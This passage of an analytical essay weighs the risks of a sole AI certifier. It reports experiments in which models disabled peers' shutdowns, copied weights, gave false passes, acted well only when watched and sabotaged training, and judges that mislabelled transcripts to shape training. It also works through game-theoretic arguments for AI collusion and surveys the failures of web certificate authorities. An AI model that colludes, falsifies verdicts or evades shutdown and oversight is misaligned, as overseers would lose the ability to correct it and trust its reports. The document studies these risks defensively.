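A certifier could approve an unsafe system because it shares the system's blind spot and misses the flaw, or because it is colluding and approves the system despite seeing the flaw. Using a more capable certifier helps only with the blind spot, and would make collusion harder to catch.

Mistakes and collusion also leave different traces. A certifier that misunderstands the voucher rule in Marlow's refund code will get it wrong whether or not anything depends on the answer, but a colluding certifier has a reason to be wrong only when the verdict matters to it. People can therefore check for collusion by looking for verdicts that change when the consequences change but the evidence stays the same.

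### What collusion would take

To collude, a certifier would need a motive, a way to recognise or reach the candidate, and a good chance of getting away with it. The motive could be a secret loyalty, a goal it shares with the candidate, reluctance to see another system shut down, or a favour it expects in return. Reaching the candidate would be easy, because a certifier questions candidates and reads their files as part of its job. The developer may also name the model it started from in the application, which could help the certifier recognise the candidate.

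Suppose collusion is worth G to the certifier if it succeeds, and costs L if people find out and replace the certifier. If the chance of discovery is q, collusion pays when

(1 − q)G > qL, or q < G/(G + L).

If the certifier would lose nine times as much by being caught colluding as it would gain by getting away with it, any chance of discovery above 10% removes the incentive to collude. Today's models may not weigh their options like this, and the threat of replacement doesn't deter a model that doesn't mind being replaced. The chance of discovery may also be small, because people might learn only years later that a certified system was unsafe, and they would then have to rule out an honest mistake by the certifier.

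### Coordinating without a message

Copies of one model might coordinate without communicating. Suppose people ask each of two copies, separately, whether the other has a dangerous flaw. Both have the flaw, and both want to stay in use. The table shows how much one copy values each outcome.

| | The other stays silent | The other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 3 | 0 |
| Report | 4 | 1 |

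Reporting is worth one point more than silence, whatever the other copy does. But two copies with the same weights will often make the same choice. If they do so with probability p, silence is worth 3p on average and reporting is worth p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p, so silence is better when p is above 2/3. Each copy can predict the other's choice from its own inclination, so neither has to send a message.

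Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. One copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so an agent that considers only what its choice causes would report. Nobody seems to know how to guarantee that a model reasons this way. A certifier and a candidate also do different jobs and see different inputs, so p would be lower than for two copies answering the same question.

The argument might extend to systems that are not copies. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* argues that some ways of reasoning are better than others, so all sufficiently capable AIs would arrive at them independently. Each could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning. This is speculative, since two systems can reason equally well and still have different goals or information.

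### Would many AIs unite against people?

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether AIs can keep one another honest. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people can readily prevent collusion, even among AIs far more capable than humans. Collusion becomes harder to sustain as more systems take part and as their knowledge, goals and roles differ more. People could have some systems propose answers and others criticize them, so that one honest critic would be enough to expose a deception. They could also control what each system sees, restrict communication to a few channels, and give each question to a model with no memory of the previous ones. Denying systems access to a shared clock would make it hard for them to time a joint action, but they could still do most useful work.

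Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the opposite view in *AGI Ruin*. He expects that twenty superintelligent AIs with different goals would cooperate with one another and not with people. The AIs could reason about each other, and each could cooperate with any other that seemed likely enough to do the same. People couldn't take part because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

Different goals would not necessarily prevent such a bargain. Suppose two AIs both want control of the same resources, which are worth 1 to whichever gets them. If one exposes the other and people then shut down both, each gets 0. If they work together against people and toss a coin for the resources, each can expect 0.5. They would be indifferent only if their goals were exact opposites, so that each counted the other's success as −1:

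0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

However, an AI could also bargain with people. If its goals partly matched theirs, it might do better by exposing the other AI than by colluding with it, particularly if people shut down only the guilty one.

Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to. Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so finding one that fails doesn't refute him. Yudkowsky accepts that people might keep fairly weak AIs from cooperating with one another, but doubts that such AIs could protect anyone from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler replies that the weaker AIs could design and test defences before the stronger ones arrive.

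Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AIs checking a plan would decide independently whether to expose it. Suppose ten AIs check a dangerous plan, and each has a 20% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If they all reason their way to the same decision, the chance is still 20%. Drexler assumes that people can design the systems to keep their decisions reasonably independent, while Yudkowsky assumes that sufficiently capable systems will recognize what the design is for and reach the same decision anyway. Nobody can yet test this on systems as capable as the ones Yudkowsky has in mind.

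### Where this leaves a single certifier

Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. A single certifier is on the wrong side of most of them.

| | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | A single certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Few | Many | Only the certifier and the candidate |
| Defectors | Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins the plan | No other checker could defect |
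| Similarity | Shared history and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Depends on which models developers use |
| Communication | Free | A few narrow channels | The certifier has to question the candidate |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | Single and hard to observe | Thousands of verdicts, many of them public |
| Knowledge | Everyone knows the situation | Systems lack strategic information | Everyone knows who the certifier is |

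His argument therefore defends using many different AIs and gives little support to relying on one. Some people who find it convincing for large, carefully designed groups still expect two very capable AIs facing each other to collude.

If very capable AIs act as one, as Yudkowsky argues, adding certifiers won't help, and people have to be able to trust the one they have. He also considers it especially dangerous to build AIs that look for deception in other AIs, because such AIs have to think about minds and how to deceive them. He would rather have an AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds, but a certifier could not do its job under that restriction.

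An authority could still use some of Drexler's precautions, such as choosing a certifier unrelated to the candidate, concealing who made the candidate, and dividing an audit into separate sessions that share no memory. But a certifier without memory can't notice that a developer has submitted the same system five times, so people or ordinary software would have to track repeat submissions.

### Models that protected other models

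Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree about future systems. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether current models protect one another. Potter and colleagues gave eight leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, work as agents at a fictional company called OpenBrain. If an agent did its work faithfully, the company would shut down another agent, its "peer". Nobody asked the agent to prevent the shutdown.

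The team's follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the six scenarios in detail. In one, company policy is to shut down any agent that averages below 80, and the agent scores 20 of the peer's answers, which deserve less than that. In another, it grades the peer's financial results from A to C. The peer has lost money, so it should get a C, which leads to shutdown. Other scenarios let the agent change the setting that controls shutdowns, or ask it to help empty a server that holds the peer's weights. One compares the agent's behaviour when it believes people are reviewing its decisions with its behaviour when it believes nobody is.

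The agent learned about the peer from a memory file that summarised 47 rounds of games testing trust and cooperation. The file gave the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

The researchers measured false marks by taking the rate at which each model marked the peer too generously when a low score meant shutdown, and subtracting its rate when the instructions did not mention shutdown. For example, a model that wrongly passed the peer in 70% of runs with the shutdown policy and 30% without it would score 40 percentage points. The subtraction removes ordinary leniency and honest mistakes, so the score largely reflects protection of the peer rather than blind spots.

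All eight models protected peers in at least some tests, including peers they recognised as uncooperative. They protected cooperative peers more often, at rates of up to 99%. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, gives figures from an earlier version with seven models. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a friendly peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes refused openly instead, and argued that its peer deserved an appeal.

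These two very high figures measure tampering, not false marks. An authority could prevent such tampering by denying the certifier control over deployment settings and any way to copy weights out, but the certifier could still misuse its verdict. The peers in these experiments also did nothing to help themselves, so this was not collusion in the full sense, though a certifier can issue a false pass without a partner.

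### The replication

In September 2026, other researchers repeated the main tests on five of the eight models. They confirmed that models protect peers, and in most scenarios protection again increased with the trust score. The size of the effect was less consistent. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original team reran its tests on Gemini 3 Flash, its results also differed from its published ones, possibly because Google had changed something without renaming the model. Fifty runs for each combination of model, scenario and peer were enough to establish the direction of the effect but not its size.

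More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash save a peer's weights more often, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often.

The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee, whom the company would fire after a low score. Across the four models in this test, how much they protected people did not differ significantly from how much they protected AIs. This counts against the idea that models are especially loyal to other AIs. It fits better with "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", one explanation the original researchers gave Fortune (2026), although they also raised the possibility of something like AI solidarity.

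A certifier with a general aversion to causing harm would be less alarming than one that sided with machines against people, but it could still issue false passes. It might approve a dangerous system because rejecting it would put a small company's staff out of work. An authority could reduce this risk by leaving information about jobs out of the application and by letting developers repair and resubmit rejected systems.

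Training might change the form of protective misbehaviour without removing it. The replication measured four kinds of it in a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of training. Their rates added up to 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points. Between the first stage and the last, copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, while behaving well only under supervision rose from 0.7 to 5.0. One small model is weak evidence about others, but the same shift in a certifier would be dangerous because people would see less misbehaviour while the risk stayed much the same.

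### Did the scenarios produce the result?

Some critics think the experiments reveal more about their design than about AI. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports the objection that the models may have recognised a simulation. It also quotes Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, who thinks "models are just doing weird things" that people should try to understand better. *The Law of Stop* (2026) similarly criticises experiments on whether models resist their own shutdown, because the dilemmas are stylised, the models often suspect a test, and nobody knows how common the behaviour is in real use.

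Kahn describes a more specific objection from research at Google DeepMind. In earlier experiments, models had schemed to prevent their own shutdown, but this almost disappeared when the prompts no longer stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team did, however, instruct the agent to keep working until it had nothing left to do, and told it that it did not need permission to complete its task.

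The follow-up paper tests many of these objections. Its researchers removed that passage, used the names of real AI companies, and gave agents peers from other model families. They replaced the trust games with a history of chats about weather, travel and astronomy. In another test, they replaced the peer's weights with a customer database to check whether agents would save any file that looked valuable. They also added explicit instructions, such as a ban on moving files between servers.

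The researchers also ran some scenarios in the ordinary software that companies use to build agents, and Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied its peer's weights there. In 16 runs, agents discovered that the simulated weights file was almost entirely zeros, and in two of these they found the program that was faking its size. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour as a result.

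In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the date on the peer's file so that the company's rule would allow the transfer. It then told the user what it had done and cited the peer's high trust score as the reason. Because the model disclosed the change, the run is stronger evidence that a model will get around a rule for a peer than that it will hide doing so.

Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied to critics that the team had never claimed the models have a genuine motive to protect their peers, and that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome. This is a reasonable reply, and a false pass does the same damage whatever caused it. But without knowing the cause, nobody can predict whether a certifier would behave the same way. If the models were playing a role that the memory file suggested, a certifier with no such file might be reliable. If they were averse to causing harm, they would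 probably have the same problem as certifiers.

Agents have also helped one another outside such experiments. In the July 2026 incident that METR and Redwood investigated, OpenAI's agents built a message board and took unauthorised actions to help their peers.

### A judge that changed its labels

The clearest evidence about judges comes from a different experiment, reported in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) on Anthropic's research blog. The researchers gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, on ethical grounds, to help with experiments designed to distress AI models or to help maintain a system for the surveillance of citizens. The judge had to label whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was "non-compliant".

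The researchers then changed how the judge believed the transcripts would be used. In the standard version, developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train future models not to refuse. In the reversed version, they would use "compliant" transcripts as bad examples, which would strengthen refusals. The transcripts and the correct label stayed the same. The table shows how often Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 90 attempts at each version.

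| What the judge was told | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Standard consequence | 85.6% |
| No stated consequence | 27.8% |
| Reversed consequence | 16.7% |
| Standard consequence, with a stricter definition of compliance | 6.7% |
| Standard consequence, with the option to decline | 4.4% |

A blind spot could explain the errors that remain when the consequence is reversed, but not the 69 percentage points that disappear. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell even further, from 74.4% to 3.3%. In their written reasoning, judges often acknowledged the refusal, then explicitly chose the wrong label because the right one would train away behaviour they considered good.

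Clearer instructions helped, though their side effects varied. Under the stricter definition, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time, while Mythos Preview mostly stopped giving valid labels. Refusing to label is acceptable because people can see that a judgement is missing. But even when explicitly allowed to decline, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 16.7% of attempts and Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7%.

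Judges from other companies made far fewer errors in the standard version, with error rates from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. This doesn't show that they are more honest in general, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to care about and did not search as hard for causes that might move other models.

The same thing happened when the judge had carried out the whole audit itself. When a "non-compliant" label would lead developers to train the refusal away, Opus 4.6 mislabelled all ten of its audits and Sonnet 4.6 seven of ten, while GPT-5.4 mislabelled none. When the consequence was reversed, none of the 30 audits was mislabelled. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote an accurate report of the refusal and then labelled the model compliant. Anyone who read the report could have caught the contradiction, but nobody could if the certifier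 inspected secret material on a sealed computer and released only "yes" or "no".

These judges were supposed to record what the model in the transcript had done, but they chose labels based on what they wanted to happen. They had made no deal with the model, and many people would sympathise with them because the refusals they protected were arguably right. A certifier that labelled systems this way would still be replacing the public's rules with its own, even if its motives were good.

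Systems that share values could also collude without communicating or even knowing about each other. In another of the report's simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a training experiment and secretly interfered with it in 11 of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues warn that a judge with the same objection might decline to report such sabotage. The two failures occurred in separate simulations with different models, so nobody has shown them happening together.

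To vet a certifier, people could give it the same evidence many times, vary what it believes will follow from a pass, and reject it if its verdicts change. Like other tests, this one would be less reliable if the certifier recognised it. People could also ask the certifier only for specific findings, such as whether a system ever exceeded its refund limit, and let a fixed rule turn those findings into a verdict. The certifier could still slant a finding, but people can check a finding against the records more easily than a one-word verdict.

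## What does the record of web certificate authorities show?

Browser makers have repeatedly withdrawn their trust from *certificate authorities*, the organisations that certify websites, while no government has yet had to withdraw its trust from an AI certifier. Software has relied on certificate authorities for about thirty years, and there are unusually detailed public records of their failures.

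### How a browser recognises a website

When a customer visits the online shop that uses Marlow, someone could intercept the connection and send back a copy of the shop's login page. As evidence that the browser has reached the real shop, the shop's server presents a certificate that links the shop's web address to a public key. An authority signs this certificate after checking that the applicant controls the address, for example by asking the applicant to put a particular file on the site.

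Every public key has a matching private key, which its owner keeps secret. In one common system, as Helme (2026) explains in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, the private key is a number d and the public key is

d × G,

where G is a fixed point on a curve and multiplying means adding G to itself d times under special rules. Computing d × G is easy, but working backwards to d is impractical if d is a random choice from roughly 10¹¹⁵ numbers. The holder of d can sign a document, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The shop's server also uses its own private key to prove that the certificate belongs to it, so a thief gains nothing by copying the certificate.

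The browser still has to decide whether to accept the authority's signature. An authority normally signs website certificates with an *intermediate* key, and certifies the intermediate key with a *root* key, which it uses rarely and guards closely. The browser follows the signatures from the shop to the intermediate to the root, and accepts the certificate if the root is in its *root store*, a list of roots that the browser's maker has approved. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep such a list. Browsers trust the listed roots without needing a signature from any other key, so these are the web's roots of trust.

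*The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* (Zeltser, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind this design, all of which turned out to be wrong: authorities would not issue fraudulent certificates, software would reject compromised certificates once they were withdrawn, and the list of roots would stay stable.

The design also let any accepted authority vouch for any site. A browser checked only that the signatures led to some root in its store, not that the site's owner had chosen that root. Even if the shop bought its certificate from the most careful authority, an attacker could impersonate it with a certificate from the most careless one. If a browser accepted 100 authorities, and each had an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A sole certifier would be safer in this respect,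 because people could concentrate on defending one target.

### A break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the government's online services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by the security company Fox-IT, reconstructs the break-in at DigiNotar. An intruder entered its web servers on 17 June 2011, reached its certificate-signing servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more.

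DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July, when a routine automated test, working again after a failure, found certificates that did not match the company's records. The company revoked the false certificates it knew about, consulted a security firm, and by the end of July believed it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed a certificate for google.com, which somebody used in August to impersonate Google. Fox-IT counted 298,140 internet addresses that had received the certificate, 95% of them in Iran, and considers this a very rough estimate of the number of people affected.

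The public alarm came on 28 August, 49 days after the first false certificate, when a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google support forum about a warning in the Chrome browser. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, so it rejected a certificate that met the ordinary standard. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

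The intruder had full control of the servers that kept DigiNotar's records, and had deleted or altered some of those records. The absence of suspicious entries therefore did not show that a server had issued no false certificates, and nobody could tell which certificates were genuine. An AI certifier that kept the only records of its own audits would leave investigators with the same problem.

### Symantec was too large to drop at once

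Symantec ran some of the oldest authorities, including VeriSign and Thawte. In January 2017 an independent researcher found 108 certificates that Symantec had issued improperly, according to Softpedia. Böck (2017) reports in *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* that some were for domains whose owners had not requested them.

Google's Chrome team then questioned Symantec for two months. Google wrote in its March 2017 proposal that the number of certificates under scrutiny had grown from 127 to at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec had also let at least four other organisations issue certificates through its systems without supervising them properly. Google considered these problems easy to identify from public information or what Symantec had shared, yet they had gone on for years.

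Google did not remove Symantec immediately, because Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates as of January 2015. Immediate removal would have given owners of affected sites no time to choose another authority, and users would have seen so many error messages that they learned to ignore them. If only one browser had shown the errors, users would also have blamed the browser.

Symantec strongly objected even to gradual removal, according to CircleID's *Google to distrust Symantec issued certificates amid misuse* (2017). Under the final timetable in Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Chrome would reject the older certificates from April 2018 and nearly all the rest from October 2018, 21 months after the problem became public. Meanwhile, Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

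In the public discussion of Google's proposal, one critic complained that it punished tens of thousands of innocent site owners. Another participant replied that once an authority has been shown to be untrustworthy, nobody can trust anything it has done. Both had a point, and a government that discovered a serious flaw in its AI certifier would face the same conflict. Most of the certified systems would probably be safe, but the certificates would no longer be good evidence of which ones were.

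### Entrust's broken promises

Entrust lost its trusted status through years of poor compliance rather than a break-in. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, listed cases including 395 certificates that gave the customer's state or province as "NA" and 322 that named the wrong legal jurisdiction. Mozilla at first considered the most recent errors relatively minor, but Entrust had deliberately continued to issue faulty certificates and was slow to revoke them. The industry's rules require an authority to revoke such certificates within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault.

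Entrust had promised in 2020 to meet these deadlines, and the browser makers and volunteers who read its public incident reports could compare that promise with what it did. Customer resistance was part of the difficulty. In one incident, Entrust listed eight customers that had objected to immediate revocation, some because they allowed no changes to their systems at the end of the year. One participant on Mozilla's mailing list wrote that an authority's main responsibility is to web users, not to the authority's customers, and another replied that shareholders might disagree. An AI certifier could face similar pressure if its operator depended on developers' fees.

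Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced on 27 June that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates, citing six years of failures. The cut-off took effect in November, and existing certificates continued to work until they expired. Mozilla's cut-off followed at the end of that month. *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (Wilson, 2024) notes that Entrust stayed in the certificate business by arranging to vet applicants for another authority, SSL.com, which would issue the certificates and take responsibility for any errors.

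### A private key equal to 4

The worst recent failure came to light in October 2026, when an outsider reported that eight intermediate keys belonging to the Indian authority eMudhra were weak. Each private key should have been a random 384-bit number, but the eight keys were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Anyone could find a key by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on until a number produced the public key in the certificate. Helme found all eight this way in less than a second on a laptop. An attacker with any one of six of these keys could have issued certificates for any website.

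The keys had been exposed since April 2025. Helme points out that the certificates passed every structural check because 4 × G is a valid point on the curve. Everyone's software had checked the format and the signatures, but apparently nobody had tried small numbers as private keys. People vetting an AI certifier could also run many checks and omit the one that would reveal a serious flaw.

The response was very fast once somebody noticed the problem. Mozilla received the report at 20:06 on 17 October and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Chrome blocked them the same evening. Slashdot's *As eMudhra Exits Cert Business, Users Face New PKI Trust Decisions* (2026) reports that eMudhra decided within days to leave the global market for website certificates.

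Browser makers have also removed several authorities for repeated or unresolved breaches of the rules. A 2025 notice in Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* series announced that Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary would be treated the same way as Entrust. The Spanish authority Firmaprofesional decided to give up one of its roots after the Chrome team told it in July 2026 that the root broke a newer rule, according to Firmaprofesional's incident report to Mozilla.

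| Authority | Alarm or notice | Cut-off | Delay | What stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | 28 August 2011 | By 3 September 2011 in most browsers | 6 days | Old and new certificates |
| Symantec | 19 January 2017 | October 2018 | 21 months | Old and new certificates |
| Entrust | 27 June 2024 | 12 November 2024 | 4½ months | New certificates |
| Chunghwa, Netlock | 30 May 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 2 months | New certificates |
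| Firmaprofesional | 10 July 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 12 weeks | New certificates |
| eMudhra | 17 October 2026 | 17 October 2026 | Hours | Everything signed with the eight keys |

The delays reflect the danger each failure posed as well as the size of the authority. DigiNotar and eMudhra had lost control of their keys, while Entrust had mostly made clerical errors and corrected them late. The best evidence that size matters is Google's explanation for its caution with Symantec, and a certifier for all AI would have a share of 100%. Even a small authority can be hard to remove where people depend on it. The Dutch tax administration kept using DigiNotar certificates, with extra precautions, after most others had been revoked, and accepted the remaining risk. After browsers dropped eMudhra, people reported on Mozilla's *eMudhra* incident page that two Indian government sites no longer loaded.

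### Logs that outsiders can check

After DigiNotar, engineers developed *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public logs that record certificates as authorities issue them. Several independent organisations run these logs. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), many browsers now reject a certificate unless it carries signed timestamps from at least two logs. A site's owner can monitor the logs and report any certificate they did not request.

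A log would be little use if its operator could quietly change old entries. A *Merkle tree*, a structure built from hashes, lets outsiders detect this without downloading the whole log. Suppose the log holds four certificates, a, b, c and d, and H is a hash function. The operator hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs:

left = H(H(a), H(b))
right = H(H(c), H(d))
root₄ = H(left, right)

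The operator signs and publishes root₄, a short string that summarizes the log and is unrelated to an authority's root key. Changing even one character of c would change H(c), then right, then root₄.

Four more certificates arrive, and the operator combines them in the same way into a single hash, new. The root of the longer log is

root₈ = H(root₄, new).

Anyone who saved root₄ can ask for new, compute H(root₄, new), and compare the result with the published root₈. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged. If the operator had replaced c, the first half of the longer log would be different, and the operator would have to break the hash function to find a value of new that, hashed with the saved root₄, still gave root₈. The check works the same way for other log sizes but needs a few more hashes.

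The tree also makes it easy to prove that a certificate is in the log. For c, the operator supplies the hashes H(d), left and new, and anyone can combine these with H(c) to compute root₈. The number of hashes supplied grows by one each time the log doubles, so a proof for a log of a billion certificates needs only about 30.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, showing one to the victim of an attack and the other to everyone else. Each log would look consistent on its own, so outsiders have to compare the roots they receive.

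Logs also depend on somebody reading them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates for Cloudflare's internet address 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare, which runs logs itself and sells a monitoring service, did not notice them. Its monitor failed to send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, and the company had not switched on alerts for all its domains because there were too many. Cloudflare then misjudged two private reports before responding to a public one in September 2025.

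The large number of harmless log entries remains a problem. In *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, Yang and Nakarikanti describe customers who switched off Cloudflare's alerts because nearly all of them concerned routine renewals. Cloudflare now hides an alert if the public key in the new log entry matches one it generated itself, because a match means that Cloudflare ordered the certificate. All other entries still set off alerts.

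### Checking from several places

A certificate authority can follow the rules and still be deceived about who controls a web address. It may check by requesting a file from the site, but an attacker who diverts internet traffic near the authority may be able to intercept the request and supply the file. Since 2025, the industry's rules have required authorities to repeat such checks from several distant points on the network. If an attacker diverts traffic in only one region, the results from that region would not match those from elsewhere.

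Checking from several places doesn't help if the false answer is the same everywhere. In autumn 2026, attackers hijacked the address systems for domains ending in .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) reports that they obtained 12 certificates for Google and YouTube domains. Checks from ten cities could all have ended at the same hijacked records. The public logs were more useful here. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) describes how the Chrome team used them to find and block certificates for other affected organisations, and CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* puts the total found in the logs at 32.

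Copies of an AI certifier would all share the same blind spots, so running more of them would not be equivalent to checking from several places. But checking from several places could help establish which model a company is running. Inspectors could send Marlow questions from ordinary customer accounts in several countries and compare the answers with those of the certified version. This could expose a company that served the certified model only to known inspectors.

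### Why withdrawing a certificate often fails

An authority that learns of a bad certificate can revoke it, but this works only if software checks for revocation. A browser can check with the authority that a certificate is still valid. Browsers have usually accepted the certificate if they got no answer, because otherwise a fault at one authority would make all its customers' sites unreachable. But an attacker who can intercept the connection to a site can often block this check too.

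Browser makers therefore began sending lists of blocked certificates straight to their users, which is how Mozilla could act against eMudhra in three hours. But Helme notes that most other software that connects to the internet, including programs that download updates or move data between companies, checks neither revocations nor the public logs by default. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a warning from Apple that some command-line tools on Macs also ignored Apple's block. No certificate signed with the weak keys appeared in the public logs, so the major browsers would have rejected any forgery, but nobody knows whether attackers used one against other software.

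A cloud company could check every hour whether an AI certifier had revoked any certificates, but someone running a copied model on a private computer might never check.

Before the DigiNotar crisis, the company's server answered "valid" for every certificate that was not on a list of revoked ones, including false certificates that nobody had discovered. Fox-IT recommended a stricter method during the crisis, and from 1 September 2011 the server answered "valid" only for certificates on a list of known good ones. Cloud companies could similarly refuse to run any AI system that was not on the certifier's current list. A forged certificate or a forgotten revocation would then not be enough to get a system running, but an error in the list could shut down a harmless one.

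### Shorter lifetimes

If revocation is unreliable, a bad certificate should at least expire soon. Google gave this reason in 2017 when it proposed a nine-month limit for Symantec's new certificates. It added that short lifetimes would let every site move to another authority within nine months if Symantec failed again.

The industry's forum of authorities and browser makers has since adopted shorter certificate lifetimes for everyone. According to the news site Machine Herald (2026), the maximum fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 by March 2029. If an attacker steals a site's key at a random time in the certificate's life, and nothing else stops its use, the key remains useful for half the lifetime on average, which is 199 days under the old maximum and about 24 under the shortest.

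Mozilla stops trusting a root key for websites when it is more than 15 years old, according to Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*. Google's *moving forward together* warns that new rules often exempt existing authorities, which lets older ones operate under outdated standards indefinitely. A government that improved its tests for AI certifiers would have to apply them to the certifier already in use as well as to its successor.

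Making certificates expire is one of the easier repairs to copy, but it would achieve less for AI. A web authority can recheck who controls an address automatically in seconds, and control may have changed since the last check. If a certifier repeats the same tests on an unchanged Marlow 2.1, it will probably repeat any mistake it made the first time. Renewal is useful when the tests or the certifier have changed, or when people have learned more about Marlow from its use. A 47-day limit would also be impractical if a proper audit took six weeks.

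### An identity can be checked, but safety has to be predicted

The web's repairs work as well as they do because a website certificate concerns a plain fact that the owner of the address can check. Google knew that it had not asked DigiNotar for a certificate. Cloudflare could recognise Fina's twelve certificates as unauthorised as soon as it looked at them, and its new filter works because Cloudflare has a list of the keys it generated.

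Nobody has a corresponding list of safe AI systems. Suppose a public log records that the certifier approved Marlow 2.1. The company behind Marlow applied for the approval, so it has no reason to object. Customers and rival companies can read the entry, but they cannot learn from it whether Marlow has a hidden flaw. They would have to test Marlow themselves or wait until it did harm. Even then, one failure would not prove that the approval was unreasonable, because a system with a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm will occasionally cause it.

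Public logs of verdicts would still be useful for other purposes. If they included rejections, which the web's logs do not, outsiders could see that a developer had submitted nearly the same system five times before it passed. They could also compare developers' approval rates for signs that the certifier had a secret loyalty. After an accident, they could find every other system approved on the same evidence. Over several years, they could compare verdicts with reported incidents to estimate how often the certifier had wrongly passed a system.

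A log could also help show whether confidential evidence has been altered. The certifier would publish only a hash of its full audit file for Marlow. If a court later demanded the file, anyone with permission to read it could confirm that nobody had changed it since the verdict. This would work after a break-in like DigiNotar's only if organisations other than the certifier's operator kept the log.

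Some claims in an AI certificate are as factual as a website's identity, such as whether the signature is genuine, the certificate has expired, or a file of weights has the stated hash. The web's methods could protect these claims well.

### Nobody else to turn to

The web also recovers from bad authorities because other organisations can remove them and site owners can switch to another authority. Google told Entrust's customers to choose one of the many other authorities that Chrome accepted. Mozilla made its own decision about Entrust a month later and could have disagreed with Google. Fina's certificates were less dangerous than they might have been because Apple, Google and Mozilla had never put Fina in their root stores, although Microsoft had.

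Separate lists also have drawbacks. Google and Mozilla chose different cut-off dates for Entrust, and a participant on Mozilla's mailing list worried that a site owner who tested in one browser could wrongly conclude that everything worked. Browser makers are also unelected private companies with a great deal of power over the authorities, but an authority that loses their confidence can't simply overrule them.

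An outside body, such as a government agency with its own experts, could have the power to dismiss a sole AI certifier. It would then play the role that browser makers play for certificate authorities, provided that it did not depend on the certifier for its information. But a sole certifier by definition has no alternatives, so developers would have nobody else to apply to. The cloud companies could each keep their own list of accepted certifiers, but every list would have the same single name on it, so they could only keep accepting that certifier's verdicts or run uncertified AI systems.

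## What happens when the only certifier fails or is captured?

A government that replaced many separate checks with one certifier might let through no more unsafe systems on average. But instead of letting through a few every year, it might let through none for decades and then a great many at once.

### The same average and a much worse worst case

Suppose 1,000 unsafe AI systems apply for certification in a year. In one arrangement, each goes through a separate check with an independent 1% chance of missing the danger. In the other, a single certifier examines all of them, with a 1% chance of a blind spot that covers all 1,000.

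| | 1,000 separate checks | One shared check |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that pass | 10 | 10 |
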